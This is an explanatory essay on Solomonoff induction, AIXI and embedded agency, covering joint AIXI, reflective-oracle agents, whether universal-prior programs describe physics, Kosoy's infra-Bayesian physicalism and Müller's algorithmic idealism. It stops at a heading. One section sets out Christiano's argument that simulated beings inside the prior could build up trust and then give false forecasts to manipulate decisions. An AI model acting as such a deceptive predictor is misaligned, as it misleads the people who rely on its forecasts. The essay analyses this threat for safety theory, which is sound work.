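Wyeth and Hutter also show that if we rescale the forecasts with Solomonoff's method, the predictor learns every computable deterministic environment, even when an opponent chooses the actions. In the copying environment, its probability for the correct reward approaches 100%.

Together, the two results show that predictions fail without rescaling because of missing probability. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong rewards, so the wrong reward's probability must also become negligible under the original predictor. Any probability that the original predictor doesn't assign to the right reward must therefore be missing. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as the agent's probability of dying. On their interpretation, the agent knows what reward it will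 get if it survives, but it repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to its own death. Rescaling fixes the predictions by removing the missing probability, but the agent can then no longer represent death in this way.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with random events, and it doesn't guarantee fast learning. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome sequence of actions itself, so it might do well in practice.

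Joint AIXI removes part of the Cartesian boundary, since its actions no longer have to come from outside the simulated world. But it still predicts a record of what one agent did and perceived. A program can account for this record by simulating a robot in a room, or by using a rule that relates later entries to earlier ones. If the aim was to predict a world instead of a stream of percepts, joint AIXI doesn't achieve it, because it only adds the agent's actions to the stream.

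### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues develop the same idea into a theory of many agents that predict one another. Their hypotheses are "universes", which are probability distributions over the whole sequence of one agent's actions and percepts and may involve other agents. The agent reweights these universes after each of its own actions as well as after each percept. Its mixture therefore yields both a self-model, which gives probabilities for its next action, and an environment model, which gives probabilities for the next percept after each possible action.

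The agent chooses its actions by setting the self-model aside and looking for the policy that would earn the most reward according to the environment model. Every action must have nonzero probability in the mixture, because otherwise the agent couldn't calculate what would follow from it. Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

The paper illustrates the effect with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent will defect if it treats the other's choice as independent of its own, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. But suppose an embedded agent expects, with 90% probability, that the other will make the same choice it does. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.1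 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so it cooperates.

The prior itself gives more weight to universes with such similarities, because they take fewer bits to describe. If an agent's program takes 5,000 bits, two unrelated agents of this size take about 10,000 bits to describe, while two copies of the same agent take only a little more than 5,000. This addresses one of the complaints in Bensinger's dialogue, that two identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other or draw conclusions about themselves from each other's calculations. Bensinger says he can learn from other people's brains because he considers himself similar to them.

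The agent's predictions converge only if its list of universes includes the true one, which contains the agent's own behaviour. Joint AIXI lacks such a list. Meulemans and colleagues obtain one with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about the probability of a program's output, even when that program also queries the oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite, so the oracle may answer at random in borderline cases. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs in its own list can use.

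An earlier version of AIXI already used reflective oracles, an approach Wyeth and Hutter consider excellent and perhaps underrated. Some of these oracles are limit computable: an algorithm can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't need better hardware, and Wyeth and Hutter find it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Bensinger's complaint about hardware upgrades therefore remains open.

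The theory doesn't solve the magnet problem either. Meulemans and colleagues state that they don't consider cases in which the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. A universe in their list can include a robot that behaves randomly after it picks up a magnet, and the self-model can predict this behaviour. But when the agent plans, it replaces the self-model in all future cycles with the policy it is optimising. So, like AIXI, it assigns a value of 11 to picking up the magnet and 10 to leaving it.

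Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023, might do better here. It optimises only its next action and uses a prediction of its own behaviour for later cycles. If it has come to predict that it would act at random after picking up the magnet, it calculates 6 for picking it up and 10 for leaving it, so it correctly leaves the magnet. But it keeps its hypotheses about itself separate from its hypotheses about the environment, so Meulemans and colleagues still class it among the agents that treat themselves as outside the world.

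In all these theories, the agent's evidence and the content of its predictions come from its own history. Meulemans and colleagues count two worlds that differ only in an unobservable teapot as the same universe. Their theory includes the agent in what it predicts, but it still predicts only a stream of actions and observations.

### Starting from a world instead

Some proposals do change what is predicted. A commenter under Bensinger's posts applies Solomonoff's prior to strings representing whole universes instead of sensory data, as Schmidhuber had done. The commenter combines this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent identifies what in the possible universes depends logically on its own output, and chooses the output with the best consequences there. Such an agent can value what happens in a room it will never see. Another commenter applies the theory to the anvil. The agent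 would find that much less of the universe depends on its decisions after the impact, and would normally count this as a loss.

Supporters claim that this agent needs no bridge rules, because it locates itself through these logical connections. Critics in the same discussion reply that the theory doesn't specify how to recognise such a connection in a universe made of particles, or which prior over universes to use. Choosing a prior is harder here than it was for Solomonoff, because no percept can correct an arbitrary prior about what is in the locked cupboard, and an agent that cares about the contents acts on that prior.

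Wyeth and Hutter describe another departure from AIXI, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012. In its most extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The agent has no separate tape for percepts or actions, and the universe can overwrite any part of the agent. This model seems to Wyeth and Hutter to capture every problem of being part of the world, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

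## The reply that the programs describe physics after all

These proposals assume that AIXI's usual hypotheses leave out the world. Several readers of Bensinger's posts rejected that assumption. One argued in 2014 that, after a long training period, the shortest programs that still fit the observations would have internal representations that "carve reality at its joints". People have inferred from what they have seen that an anvil on the head would end their experience. The commenter took human reasoning to be computable, so some program in AIXI's list can make the same inference, and after enough evidence such programs should be among the shortest that still fit.

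Commenters on Mergimio H. Doefevmil's post *Solomonoff's solipsism* made a similar reply. One described a program containing general rules for a universe, 13.7 billion years of its history and the details of one observer's senses. The program might give a 90% probability that this observer's first bit will be 0. It forecasts a one-dimensional sequence, but it does so by modelling a universe, and its weight is very small but not zero. Doefevmil answered that such a larger reality is "an extra add-on" that appears nowhere in Solomonoff's theory. The commenter replied that the theory allows any computable model that predicts the sequence, including those that would also describe a larger reality "if queried in that way". Doefevmil is right if the hypotheses are distributions over sequences, and the commenter is right if they are programs.

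Every program that fits the data has a weight above zero, so the reply works only if programs that describe a world have a large share of the weight. The fullest argument that they do is in the Arbital dialogue, which Yudkowsky published in December 2015 and reposted in March 2021 as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*. Its sceptic complains that a "Cartesian wall" separates the predictor from its environment, and would prefer a theory about a simple universe that contains the reasoner. The enthusiast replies that the predictor makes only a limited number of errors relative to any program that reasons the way the sceptic prefers. If treating the predictor as part of the universe improves predictions, programs that do so will quickly gain weight.

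That answer concerns predictions, and a program that doesn't model a world might predict just as well. The rest of the argument is that the laws of physics are short and that the address of an observer is, by Hutter's estimates, shorter still. Together they are far shorter than a stream that grows by 4 billion bits a second. It is hard to see how a program without physics could be as short and still predict what the robot will see when it knocks over a glass.

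### Length and running time

M weights a program by its length, not by its running time or memory. So even though the predictor is scored only on percepts, a program gains no weight merely by computing only what the observer can see.

The dialogue illustrates this with the discovery of galaxies. When someone first suggested that some hazy patches in the sky were huge, distant collections of stars, opponents cited Ockham's razor because the suggestion greatly increased the number of stars. The enthusiast replies that simplicity should depend on the number of lines of code. Each added line is a choice among alternatives, and the reasoner has to divide its probability among them. Running the same code for longer involves no such choice, so a program that already contains the laws for stars can produce a billion more galaxies without new instructions.

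The sceptic adds that the positions of the stars needn't lengthen the theory much either. A theory that specified the exact positions of a hundred billion stars would be very long, but an observer who sees only a haze can add up the weights of all the arrangements that would look like that haze.

Leaving things out, on the other hand, usually takes extra code. According to the enthusiast, standard physics doesn't place an edge at the limit of what we can see with telescopes, so a program with such an edge needs an additional law to create it. If that law takes 300 bits, the program has 2^300 times less weight than the one without the edge. Similarly, a program that moves every particle according to the laws of physics needs an additional instruction to skip the particles inside the locked cupboard.

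There are exceptions, because how much extra code it takes to leave something out depends on the universal machine. Some programming languages use "lazy" evaluation, calculating a value only when another calculation needs it. On a universal machine that worked this way, a program for the whole house would automatically skip the inside of the cupboard, since the camera's signal never depends on it. The program would still define the cupboard's contents without computing them, just as the formula for a curve defines points that nobody plots.

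Schmidhuber's speed prior does penalise the extra computation. The dialogue discusses it together with Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that each doubling of the running time counts as much as one extra bit. Suppose one program takes a trillion steps to compute a room and everything around it, while another takes a million steps because it computes only what is in view. The second program is about 2^20 times faster, so it can be up to 20 bits longer, to hold the instructions for leaving things out, before it loses its advantage on Levin's measure. Under Solomonoff's prior, those 20 bits would give it about a millionth of the slower program's weight.

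For quantum physics, the penalty is far larger. Researchers suspect, but haven't proved, that an ordinary computer needs exponentially more time to do the work of a quantum computer. Simulating a quantum computer with a million qubits, its units of memory, might then take about 2^1,000,000 steps, which would mean a penalty of a million bits. The enthusiast rejects the speed prior because it gives a universe with such a machine almost no prior probability. A predictor that used the speed prior anyway would favor programs that leave out whatever is out of sight much more strongly. The reply therefore depends on penalizing programs only for their length, as M does.

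### A light on a ring

We can test the reply on a world small enough to work out in full. It is a ring of 16 cells, one of which is lit. At every tick, the light moves one cell clockwise. A camera watches a single cell and reports 1 when the light is there and 0 otherwise, so the stream repeats a pattern of fifteen 0s and a 1.

A program for this world needs c bits of fixed code for the ring, 4 bits for the light's starting cell and 4 bits for the cell that the camera watches. The alternative is a counter that prints a 1 once every 16 ticks. It needs d bits of fixed code and 4 bits for the tick on which the first 1 comes. The world program seems to be at a disadvantage because it has to specify two positions, while the counter specifies only one number.

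But the stream depends only on the distance from the light to the camera. If the first 1 arrives after five ticks, the light may have started at cell 0 with the camera at cell 5, or at cell 1 with the camera at cell 6, and so on around the ring. Sixteen programs print the same stream, and M adds up their weights:

16 × 2^(−(c + 8)) = 2^(−(c + 4)).

The counter's weight is 2^(−(d + 4)). The positions therefore add 4 bits in both cases, and only the lengths of the fixed code differ. If the code for the ring is 3 bits longer, the counter has eight times the combined weight of the sixteen world programs. Comparing the counter with just one of them would give a ratio of 128 and underestimate their combined weight by a factor of sixteen.

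The counter arguably contains the ring. It stores a number that rises by one at each tick and returns to 0 after 15. We can interpret this number as the distance the light has travelled since it last passed the camera. To find out whether the light is now five cells beyond the camera, we check whether the number is 5. We can use the counter to answer any question about the ring in this way except which cell is number 0, and on an unmarked ring that is only a matter of labelling.

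However, the counter also fits a lamp that flashes on every sixteenth tick, or a carousel with one red horse among sixteen. It has the structure that all three share, and nothing in its code singles out the ring. With the ring program, we can find out what a second camera four cells further on would report just by changing the address from which the program reads. We can get that answer from the counter only if we already know about the ring and can translate the question. So the counter contains the ring in the sense that a suitable interpreter could recover it, but the interpreter would already have to include most of the ring's description.

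The example is also unusually favorable to the counter, because nothing on the ring stays out of sight. Every statement about where the light is now is equivalent to a statement about when the camera will next report a 1. To see whether a program needs things that never come into view, we need a world that contains such things.

### Rule 30

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at the same time according to a fixed rule. Each cell is either 0 or 1. If a cell or its right neighbour is 1, the cell's next state is the opposite of its left neighbour's state. If both are 0, its next state is the same as its left neighbour's. Suppose the row is endless, only one cell starts as 1, and a camera watches that cell.

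| Tick | The centre cell and three cells on each side | Camera's report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 **1** 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 **1** 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 **0** 0 1 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 **1** 1 1 1 | 1 |

The camera's reports begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continue without any obvious pattern. The known short programs for this stream also compute the neighbouring cells, which the camera never sees. A program that applies the rule row by row computes a million cells to print the first 1,000 reports, and the camera sees only 1,000 of them. About half of the million are too far from the centre to affect any of these reports, but a program that skipped them would need extra code, including the number 1,000. In an endless stream, any cell might affect a later report.

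Nobody has proved that a short program for this stream has to compute the neighbours. There is no general method for checking that a program is the shortest one for its output, so we can't rule out a shorter formula that gives the centre cell directly. In 2019 Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the rule, offered prizes for answers to questions about this column of cells, including whether it ever begins to repeat and whether its nth entry can be computed in fewer than about n steps. A faster method would matter to M only if its program were also shorter than the obvious one.

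The starting row matters as well. Suppose coin tosses had set every cell in it. Changing only the starting cell n places to the left of the camera always changes its report at tick n. No earlier report depends on that cell, so each new report is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before.

As on the ring, the unseen cells cancel out. Very many starting rows lead to the same n reports, and the programs for them have a joint penalty of n bits, the same as for n coin tosses. The stream therefore contains no trace of Rule 30, even though the rule can be written in one line. The coin-tossing program has shorter fixed code, so it keeps more weight than the programs that run Rule 30, however long the stream gets.

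### A second camera

The example now has a second camera, on the cell to the right of the first cell. The two visible cells are A and B, and C is the unseen cell to the right of B.

B is 1 on about half of all ticks, and whenever it is, the rule makes B's next state the opposite of A's present state. A program that tosses coins for both cameras gives the correct report a probability of one half each time this happens, so it loses at least one bit every two ticks on average. If the programs that run Rule 30 have 200 more bits of fixed code, they catch up within about 400 ticks.

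We could patch the coin program so that it tosses for B only when B was 0, but the rule produces other regularities. Suppose A is 1 and B is 0, and B is still 0 at the next tick. This can happen only if C was 1. A cell that is 1 and has a 0 on its left stays 1, so C is still 1. B's next state must therefore be the opposite of A's present state, but the patched program would still toss for it because B is 0. A program can predict B correctly here by working out the state of C, which neither camera has ever shown, or by including another patch. But longer histories lead to more regularities of this kind, and each patch adds code that a program running the rule doesn't need.

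The score depends only on A and B, but a program that computes C predicts them better than the coin program does. On this reply, our own percepts are more like the view from two cameras than the view from one. This seems very likely, since a webcam with two million pixels records many correlations between neighbouring points and between successive frames. But it depends on how much of the world's order reaches the camera, and no theorem about M guarantees that enough of it does.

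It also takes time for the data to outweigh a difference in length. In the dialogue's example, a one-bit program always gives a 1 a probability of 99%, while a program for Laplace's rule takes 200 bits. If half the symbols are 0s, Laplace's rule overtakes the shorter program within about 100 symbols. For a webcam, suppose a physics program is 14,400 bits longer than an ordinary video compressor, leaving aside the contents of the room, which both have to specify. If the compressor needs 500 more bits than the physics program to encode each frame, it loses its lead in half a second. If the camera faces a bare wall and the difference is one bit per frame, the compressor leads for four minutes, and with the lens cap on it might lead forever.

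### What a program computes and what exists

Even if the shortest program for a stream of observations computes a world, someone using the program doesn't have to believe that everything it computes exists. If a camera films a board on which a chess computer moves the pieces, a program that predicts the moves might run the same search as the chess computer and work through millions of positions that never occur on the board. It would also compute the positions that do occur. Both kinds are patterns of bits on the work tape, and the code doesn't have to mark which are real. We can tell them apart because we know how chess computers work.

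The reply therefore needs a rule for deciding which parts of a calculation describe things that exist. M doesn't supply one, because it uses only the programs' output. *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*, a list of lessons from someone who has studied AIXI for several years, includes the related point that it is "easier to build a strong predictive model than to understand its ontology", meaning its account of what exists. This is because anyone who has the averaged forecasts can predict the sequence without knowing the weights behind them.

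The universal machine also influences how a program divides up the world. One critic of Solomonoff induction points out that a machine based on an object-oriented programming language would be biased towards descriptions in terms of objects, while one based on a procedural language would favour descriptions in terms of processes. Each machine could still express the other kind of description, contrary to what the critic suggests, because any universal machine can imitate another, but the imitation takes extra bits. Two predictors that agree about every future percept could therefore disagree permanently about whether the world more probably consists of objects or processes.

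In the dialogue, the enthusiast says that the predictor's list of programs includes a copy of the sceptic, thinking whatever the sceptic is thinking. The sceptic replies that natural selection produced human beings, but population genetics doesn't explain how intelligence works. Similarly, a method that gives weight to programs with a good understanding of the world may lack that understanding itself. The sceptic adds that his own reasoning about molecules, cells and people doesn't feel like building one large piece of code that reproduces observations. The enthusiast agrees that Solomonoff induction may lead to good reasoning without being all of it.

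This concession limits the reply without refuting it. The predictor's hypotheses, taken as programs, still contain more than percepts. But the argument about length supports only the claim that some heavily weighted programs compute a physical world, which is weaker than the claim that the predictor believes in one.

### A thousand quantum measurements

M also adds up the weights of programs that disagree about what is unobserved. Physicists disagree in this way about quantum theory. In collapse theories, a measurement makes one possible outcome happen and removes the others. In the many-worlds theory, every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe, and we see only our own.

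The enthusiast in the dialogue applies the argument about length to the dispute over many-worlds, whose opponents object to its extra branches. Those branches take up only memory and running time, whereas the rule that removes them adds a line of code, so Solomonoff's prior should favour leaving the rule out.

That argument covers only the code for the universe. Suppose a camera has filmed a device measuring 1,000 particles, with outcomes 0 and 1 equally likely each time. A program based on collapse needs the laws, the rule for collapse and 1,000 bits that specify which outcomes happened. A program based on many-worlds can compute all 2^1000 branches from the laws alone. But only programs that print the camera's actual stream count toward M, so this program also needs about 1,000 bits to pick out the branch to print.

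A reader explains in a comment under the dialogue why this penalty is unavoidable. A small, fixed amount of extra code can turn any program that gives probabilities for the next bit into one that decodes a stored string into the data. The stored string needs about as many bits as the original program would have lost through uncertain forecasts. Random events therefore carry about the same penalty whether a program stores them or assigns probabilities to them.

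Many-worlds also loses some of its advantage in program length if the outcomes are not equally likely. Suppose that 0 comes up 90% of the time. A collapse program can use short codes for common outcomes, so it needs only about 469 bits for a typical record of 1,000 measurements. A many-worlds program that gave every branch an address of the same length would still need 1,000 bits. To match the collapse program, it has to give shorter addresses to branches with higher probabilities under quantum theory, which takes an extra instruction in the part of the program that reads out one branch. That instruction offsets at least part of the reduction in length from leaving out collapse.

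The relative weight of the two theories then depends on how long these two instructions are on a given machine, and further measurements never change it. Both programs describe physics in great detail, but only one includes an enormous number of other worlds. M combines them into a single forecast that contains no sign of this difference.

### Programs that simulate someone else's universe

A heavily weighted program might describe physics other than ours. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argued for this possibility in a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later presented the argument in more detail and with more examples.

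In this argument, a camera's stream is an unnatural thing to read out of a universe, because a program has to find the Earth, find the camera and interpret the magnetic state of part of a hard drive. A much simpler universe could run for so long that intelligent beings evolve and spread through it. These beings could discover that their physics has a very short program. They could also realise that people in other universes might use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that the beings' own actions could affect those people's forecasts.

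These beings work out the simplest ways to read data out of their universe, such as from the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. They simulate other universes, including ours, and look for cameras whose recordings someone feeds into a universal predictor. They copy such a recording into the places where a short program would read it. A program consisting of their universe's laws and this simple readout then predicts our camera correctly. Once the program has enough weight, they can change the signal when a false forecast would serve their purposes. A commenter on Bensinger's posts had already imagined something similar in 2014, a program inside AIXI that sometimes wants to "burn your credibility" on one false prediction to influence what AIXI does.

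Christiano guessed that beings of this kind might account for more than a billionth of the interesting part of the prior. At a billionth, their program starts with a disadvantage of 30 bits. They must also pick out our camera's stream from all the streams they could copy. This would take as many bits as describing our universe and camera directly, except that they can ignore every stream that nobody uses for an important decision. If the useful streams make up one part in 2^50 of the prior, ignoring the rest saves 50 bits, and their program is 20 bits ahead of the direct one. If the useful streams make up one part in 2^20, it is 10 bits behind.

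One critic objects that the beings cannot know how the program reads out their universe. The machine writes its output on a tape that has no effect on anything inside the simulation, so the beings could never learn whether a signal had reached it. Christiano has answered that they don't need to know, because they can use many channels at once, and a signal designed for easy reading needs a shorter readout than an ordinary camera on Earth does. The critic also argues that a program could restrict itself to useful streams without simulating any beings. Such a program would gain the same advantage, and it would contain no one with a reason to deceive.

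Nobody can calculate these lengths, so the argument shows that this result is possible, not that it is likely. If Christiano is right, the reply about physics is only partly correct. As long as the program's forecasts are correct, it does compute our room and camera, because the beings have to simulate them to copy the recording. But anyone who took the program's basic laws to be the laws of our universe would be wrong, and no percept would reveal the mistake until the signal changed. The false forecast would then eliminate the program, but perhaps only after someone had acted on that forecast.

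### The price of a bridge rule

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on AI alignment, raised a more general objection in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). In Solomonoff's theory and in AIXI, a hypothesis has to predict percepts, so a physical theory needs a bridge rule. The rule adds to the length, and the true physical hypothesis therefore has less weight than its laws alone would give it. Kosoy's own theory drops this requirement. Its hypotheses concern the physical world and the computations that take place in it, and the agent identifies itself with the places where its own program runs. (The first part of the name refers to the use of sets of probability distributions where ordinary Bayesian reasoning uses a single one.)

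How much the extra length matters depends on the competing program, since a program without a world also has to contain whatever information determines the stream. On the ring, the counter needed 4 bits for the timing of the first 1, the same as the joint penalty for the positions of the light and the camera. The length of a single bridge rule can also overstate the penalty, because M sums over all the rules that lead to the same percepts.

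Even with a very long bridge rule, a program that contains physics can eventually overtake a rival that predicts less well. Suppose the rule takes a million bits, far more than Hutter's guess for all the laws of physics. If the program with physics needs 500 fewer bits per frame than a video compressor, it makes up the million bits in 2,000 frames, or about 33 seconds.

Kosoy's objection is much stronger when rival programs make the same forecasts. The beings in Christiano's story can design their signal so that a very short bridge rule will read it, while our universe contains an ordinary camera that nobody built for this purpose. If the two bridge rules differed in length by a million bits, a century of video would not reduce that difference. A prior that ignored the length of the bridge rule would remove this particular advantage, but it would no longer be a prior over percept streams,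 and its users would have to defend it without the convergence theorem.

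## Müller's theory, from 2017: taking the observer's stream as fundamental

Unlike Kosoy, Markus Müller keeps the prior over percept streams and does not start from a physical world. Solomonoff used M to guess what an unknown source would produce next. In Müller's theory there is no source behind the stream, and a version of M gives the actual chances of what an observer will experience.

### From a method of prediction to a law of nature

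A chance in this sense is like the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes. In *Law without law*, Müller imagines an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect has a large chance of being in a falling state next, although it has no beliefs about tables. Solomonoff's reasoner uses M because it doesn't know the source of its data, whereas for Müller the probabilities would be the same even for someone who knew everything.

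Müller mainly wants a theory that can answer, at least in principle, a kind of question that physics doesn't. *Algorithmic idealism* opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate their brain. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that there is a human being now and will be a running program later, and that there is nothing more to know. Asking the simulated patient wouldn't help, because it would remember the hospital and answer yes either way. Müller's second motive is his doubt about an objective world, which he draws from quantum theory.

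Müller's proposal extends a method that already works. The known laws of physics seem to be computable, so in the long run Solomonoff's predictor would match the forecasts of our best physical theories. On his website, he summarises his theory as "Just assume that universal induction would in principle work in all regimes", including those with duplicated or simulated people.

This is a large step, because a method can predict events well without being the law that governs them. The convergence theorem also shows that M predicts well because the source is computable. Müller can't use that explanation at the fundamental level, because he has replaced the source with chances that are not computable.

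Other people also cannot check what the theory implies for the patient. Müller accepts this and hopes that success in ordinary physics will make the private predictions credible. But in ordinary physics the theory is designed to agree with whatever computable laws fit the data, so its success counts in its favour only if it also explains something that physics takes for granted, such as why there are simple laws.

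### The bit model

Müller calls an observer's condition at one moment a self state, or an "observer state" in his earlier papers. It includes the observer's current experiences and all its memories, conscious or not, but not, for example, the craters on the far side of the Moon unless the observer has seen a picture of them. His first postulate is that everything true of an observer at a given moment, including its past and future, depends only on its self state. His second is that the next self state is random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign.

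McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, state Müller's view as "You are an unembedded pattern." Many philosophers think of a person as a pattern, but they usually place it in a particular brain at a particular location. In Müller's view, a brain can represent your self state, much as five fingers can represent the number five, but you are not located in the brain. The paper is a debate in which the philosopher Kelvin McQueen defends the ordinary view that we all live in one external world.

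Self states are mathematical objects, neither mental nor material, and most of them have nothing to do with people. Müller therefore writes on his website that the theory is "not actually a form of idealism", but in the debate he defends it as a version of idealism.

The bit model is his preliminary mathematical version. Every self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s. An observer in state x moves next to x0 or x1, and the chance of bit b is

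P(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Müller treats Solomonoff's rescaled forecast as a law. If the toy machine described earlier were universal, an observer in state 010 would have a 90% chance of moving to 0101 and a 10% chance of moving to 0100. This doesn't require a computer to exist, because Müller uses the machine only to define the probabilities.

No step in the bit model deletes a bit, so a self state is the observer's whole stream so far. Müller considers this a defect, since people forget things, and he hopes to replace the model with one that allows forgetting.

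The rescaling also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the chance of death, so the stream never ends. In Müller's example, Alice and Bob see a meteorite approaching, and in Alice's world it has a 99% chance of hitting Bob. Bob must still move to another self state, so he has no matching 99% chance of his own stream ending. Müller calls this subjective immortality. He suspects that in a better model the impact would erase most of Bob's memory and his journey through self states would start over.

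The formula gives different numbers on different universal machines. Müller counts as predictions only the results that hold whichever machine we choose, provided we then keep to it, so he doesn't look for the right machine. In a dialogue he wrote, a physicist who knows only Newton's mechanics complains that quantum theory gives only probabilities. A quantum physicist then complains that Müller's theory doesn't even give exact probabilities. The reply to both is that nature doesn't contain the missing detail.

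Müller's theory claims that the arbitrariness of the machine, otherwise an objection, is a feature of reality. For any single state, some choice of machine gives the next bit almost any probability between 0 and 1, so the theory makes firm predictions only about long streams.

### How a world appears

Müller first shows that regularities tend to last. Suppose a stream has had a regularity that a computer can test at every step so far, such as more than 90% of its bits being 1s. The chance that the regularity holds at the next step then approaches 100% as the stream grows. If the regularity takes 100 bits to describe, the chances of a first failure at each step add up to at most about 69, however long the stream, so nearly all of them must be very small.

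The main theorem concerns a whole world. Let W be a computable world, possibly with random events, and add a computable pointer that finds the observer's string in W as it grows. Together they determine a probability distribution μ_W over the observer's stream. The theorem states that

with probability at least 2^(−K(μ_W)), the difference between P(y | x₁…xₙ) and μ_W(y | x₁…xₙ) goes to zero as n grows,

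where y is what the observer learns next and K(μ_W) is the program length of μ_W. From then on, the observer can predict its experiences by pretending to live in W.

The number comes from the same step as in the proof of Solomonoff's convergence theorem. With probability 2^(−K(μ_W)), the coin flips that define M begin with the shortest program for μ_W, and the machine then prints the stream of an observer in W. On almost every such stream, M's forecasts approach those of μ_W. Rescaling M to get P never lowers the probability of a string, so the result holds for P too.

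In the usual use of Solomonoff induction, a computable world produces the data and the predictor learns to imitate it. In the theorem, the data instead follow the predictor's own probabilities and sometimes begin to look as if a computable world had produced them. Müller calls this "Inverse Solomonoff Induction" and describes the computations behind such worlds as "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions".

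He also finds a counterpart to the Big Bang. A computation with a short program starts in a simple state and becomes more complicated, so observers who reconstruct the past of their world should arrive at a simple beginning. This is suggestive, but a program doesn't have to compute events in the order they happen, so a simple start to the computation may not be a simple start to the world's history.

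### What the lower bound leaves open

The guaranteed probability is extremely small for any interesting world. For our own, using the earlier figures of 16,000 bits for physics and 400 for the pointer, it is 2^(−16,400), or about one in 10^4937. For a fair coin with a 6-bit program, it is one in 64. If we read the bounds as a guide to what most observers experience, we should expect noise or endless repetition much more often than a world with planets.

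Worlds could still be common even though the bound for each one is tiny. There are enormously many programs of around 16,400 bits, so an observer might be very likely to end up in one of their worlds without being likely to end up in any particular one. To find out, we would need to know the total probability of converging to some computable distribution, and Müller says he doesn't know whether that total is 1. Even if it were, it would include the probability of converging to the coin or the string of endless 0s.

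His claim that observers will probably find themselves in a simple world therefore goes beyond the theorem. The theory implies more about observers who already have a rich record. Suppose a self state contains a billion bits, and a program for our physics gives this exact record a probability of 2^(−1,000,000) because most of its detail follows from the laws. The coin gives it 2^(−1,000,000,000). The coin's program is 16,394 bits shorter, but that difference is now negligible, and physics has about 2^999,000,000 times as much weight.

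Müller makes the same point with the Earth. He imagines dividing everything within a kilometre of sea level into cubes a billionth of a metre wide and recording what each contains. The record would include fossils, films and the astronomical photographs in libraries. A universal predictor could in principle work out the laws of physics from this record and forecast what the Earth will do next. Similarly, someone whose memories fit a lawful world has good reason, on this theory, to expect the world to remain lawful. So the theory is better at explaining why order continues than why an observer finds order in the first place.

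The theorem also establishes less about a world than its wording suggests, because the chances converge to μ_W, a distribution over one observer's stream. To get a world, we have to choose a program that generates this distribution, and Müller acknowledges that several equally short programs might do so by different computations. He conjectures that the number of such programs never exceeds some fixed bound. If two of them differ about the teapot in the locked cupboard, nothing in his theory makes one of them correct.

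### When two observers share a world

Suppose that Alice's experiences have converged to those of a simple world, and that she meets Bob in it. Her world gives probabilities for what will happen in Bob's brain, which Müller calls third-person chances. But Bob is also a self state, and his own first-person chances come from P. If we all live in one world, the two sets of chances must agree. Müller can't assume that they do, so he has to prove it. If they disagreed, Alice might be almost certain to see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, while Bob was almost certain to experience something else.

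He proves that P and the third-person chances agree in the long run if Bob's record in Alice's world never loses anything and never permanently stops growing. The third-person chances then form a computable distribution, and by Solomonoff's convergence theorem P approaches it with probability one under the probabilities of Alice's world. In this sense, Alice and Bob come to share a world, although neither is in it.

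Real people have finite records, so we also need to know how long a record must be. McQueen and Müller's condition is K(x) ≫ K(P_3rd), which means that Bob's state must be much more complex than the shortest program for his third-person chances. That program contains the laws of Alice's world and a pointer to Bob. If it is 16,400 bits long, a person's memories probably meet the condition easily, because they contain so many accidental details. The condition is not always necessary. In a deterministic world, Bob's state may never be much more complex than the laws and the pointer that generate it, yet the theorem still guarantees eventual agreement.

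If Bob's state is too simple, his first-person chances can differ from what Alice sees. Suppose the state takes 500 bits to describe. A program of about 520 bits can print it and then print 0 forever. This program has at least 2^15,880 times the weight of the program for Alice's world, so it counts for far more in Bob's first-person chances. Müller calls such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie". He argues for the condition that Bob's state not be too simple, but doesn't prove it.

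The name is misleading, because Müller doesn't think that the Bob whom Alice sees lacks experience. That Bob has a self state, but few observers in Bob's earlier state would go on to reach it. In later work, Müller therefore speaks of changelings, after the infants that demons in medieval folklore swapped for human ones. In his example, you have been watching Charlie, an inhabitant of a simulated world running on your desk. You then place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside Charlie's house. If this adds 500 bits to the shortest description of the simulation, Charlie's own chance of meeting the rabbit is smaller by a factor of about 2^500. Charlie almost certainly continues in the world without the rabbit, while the figure on your screen sees it.

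Müller also concludes from the theory that switching off a simulation doesn't kill anyone in it. If a simulation receives nothing from outside, it only displays a computation that exists mathematically anyway, so he compares running a cruel one to watching a documentary about a war. Once the programmers intervene or talk to the inhabitants, their actions can affect the inhabitants' chances, and cruelty becomes wrong. Someone who believes that the running computer produces the suffering would reject the first conclusion, and the theorems don't support that conclusion without the postulates.

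### Boltzmann brains

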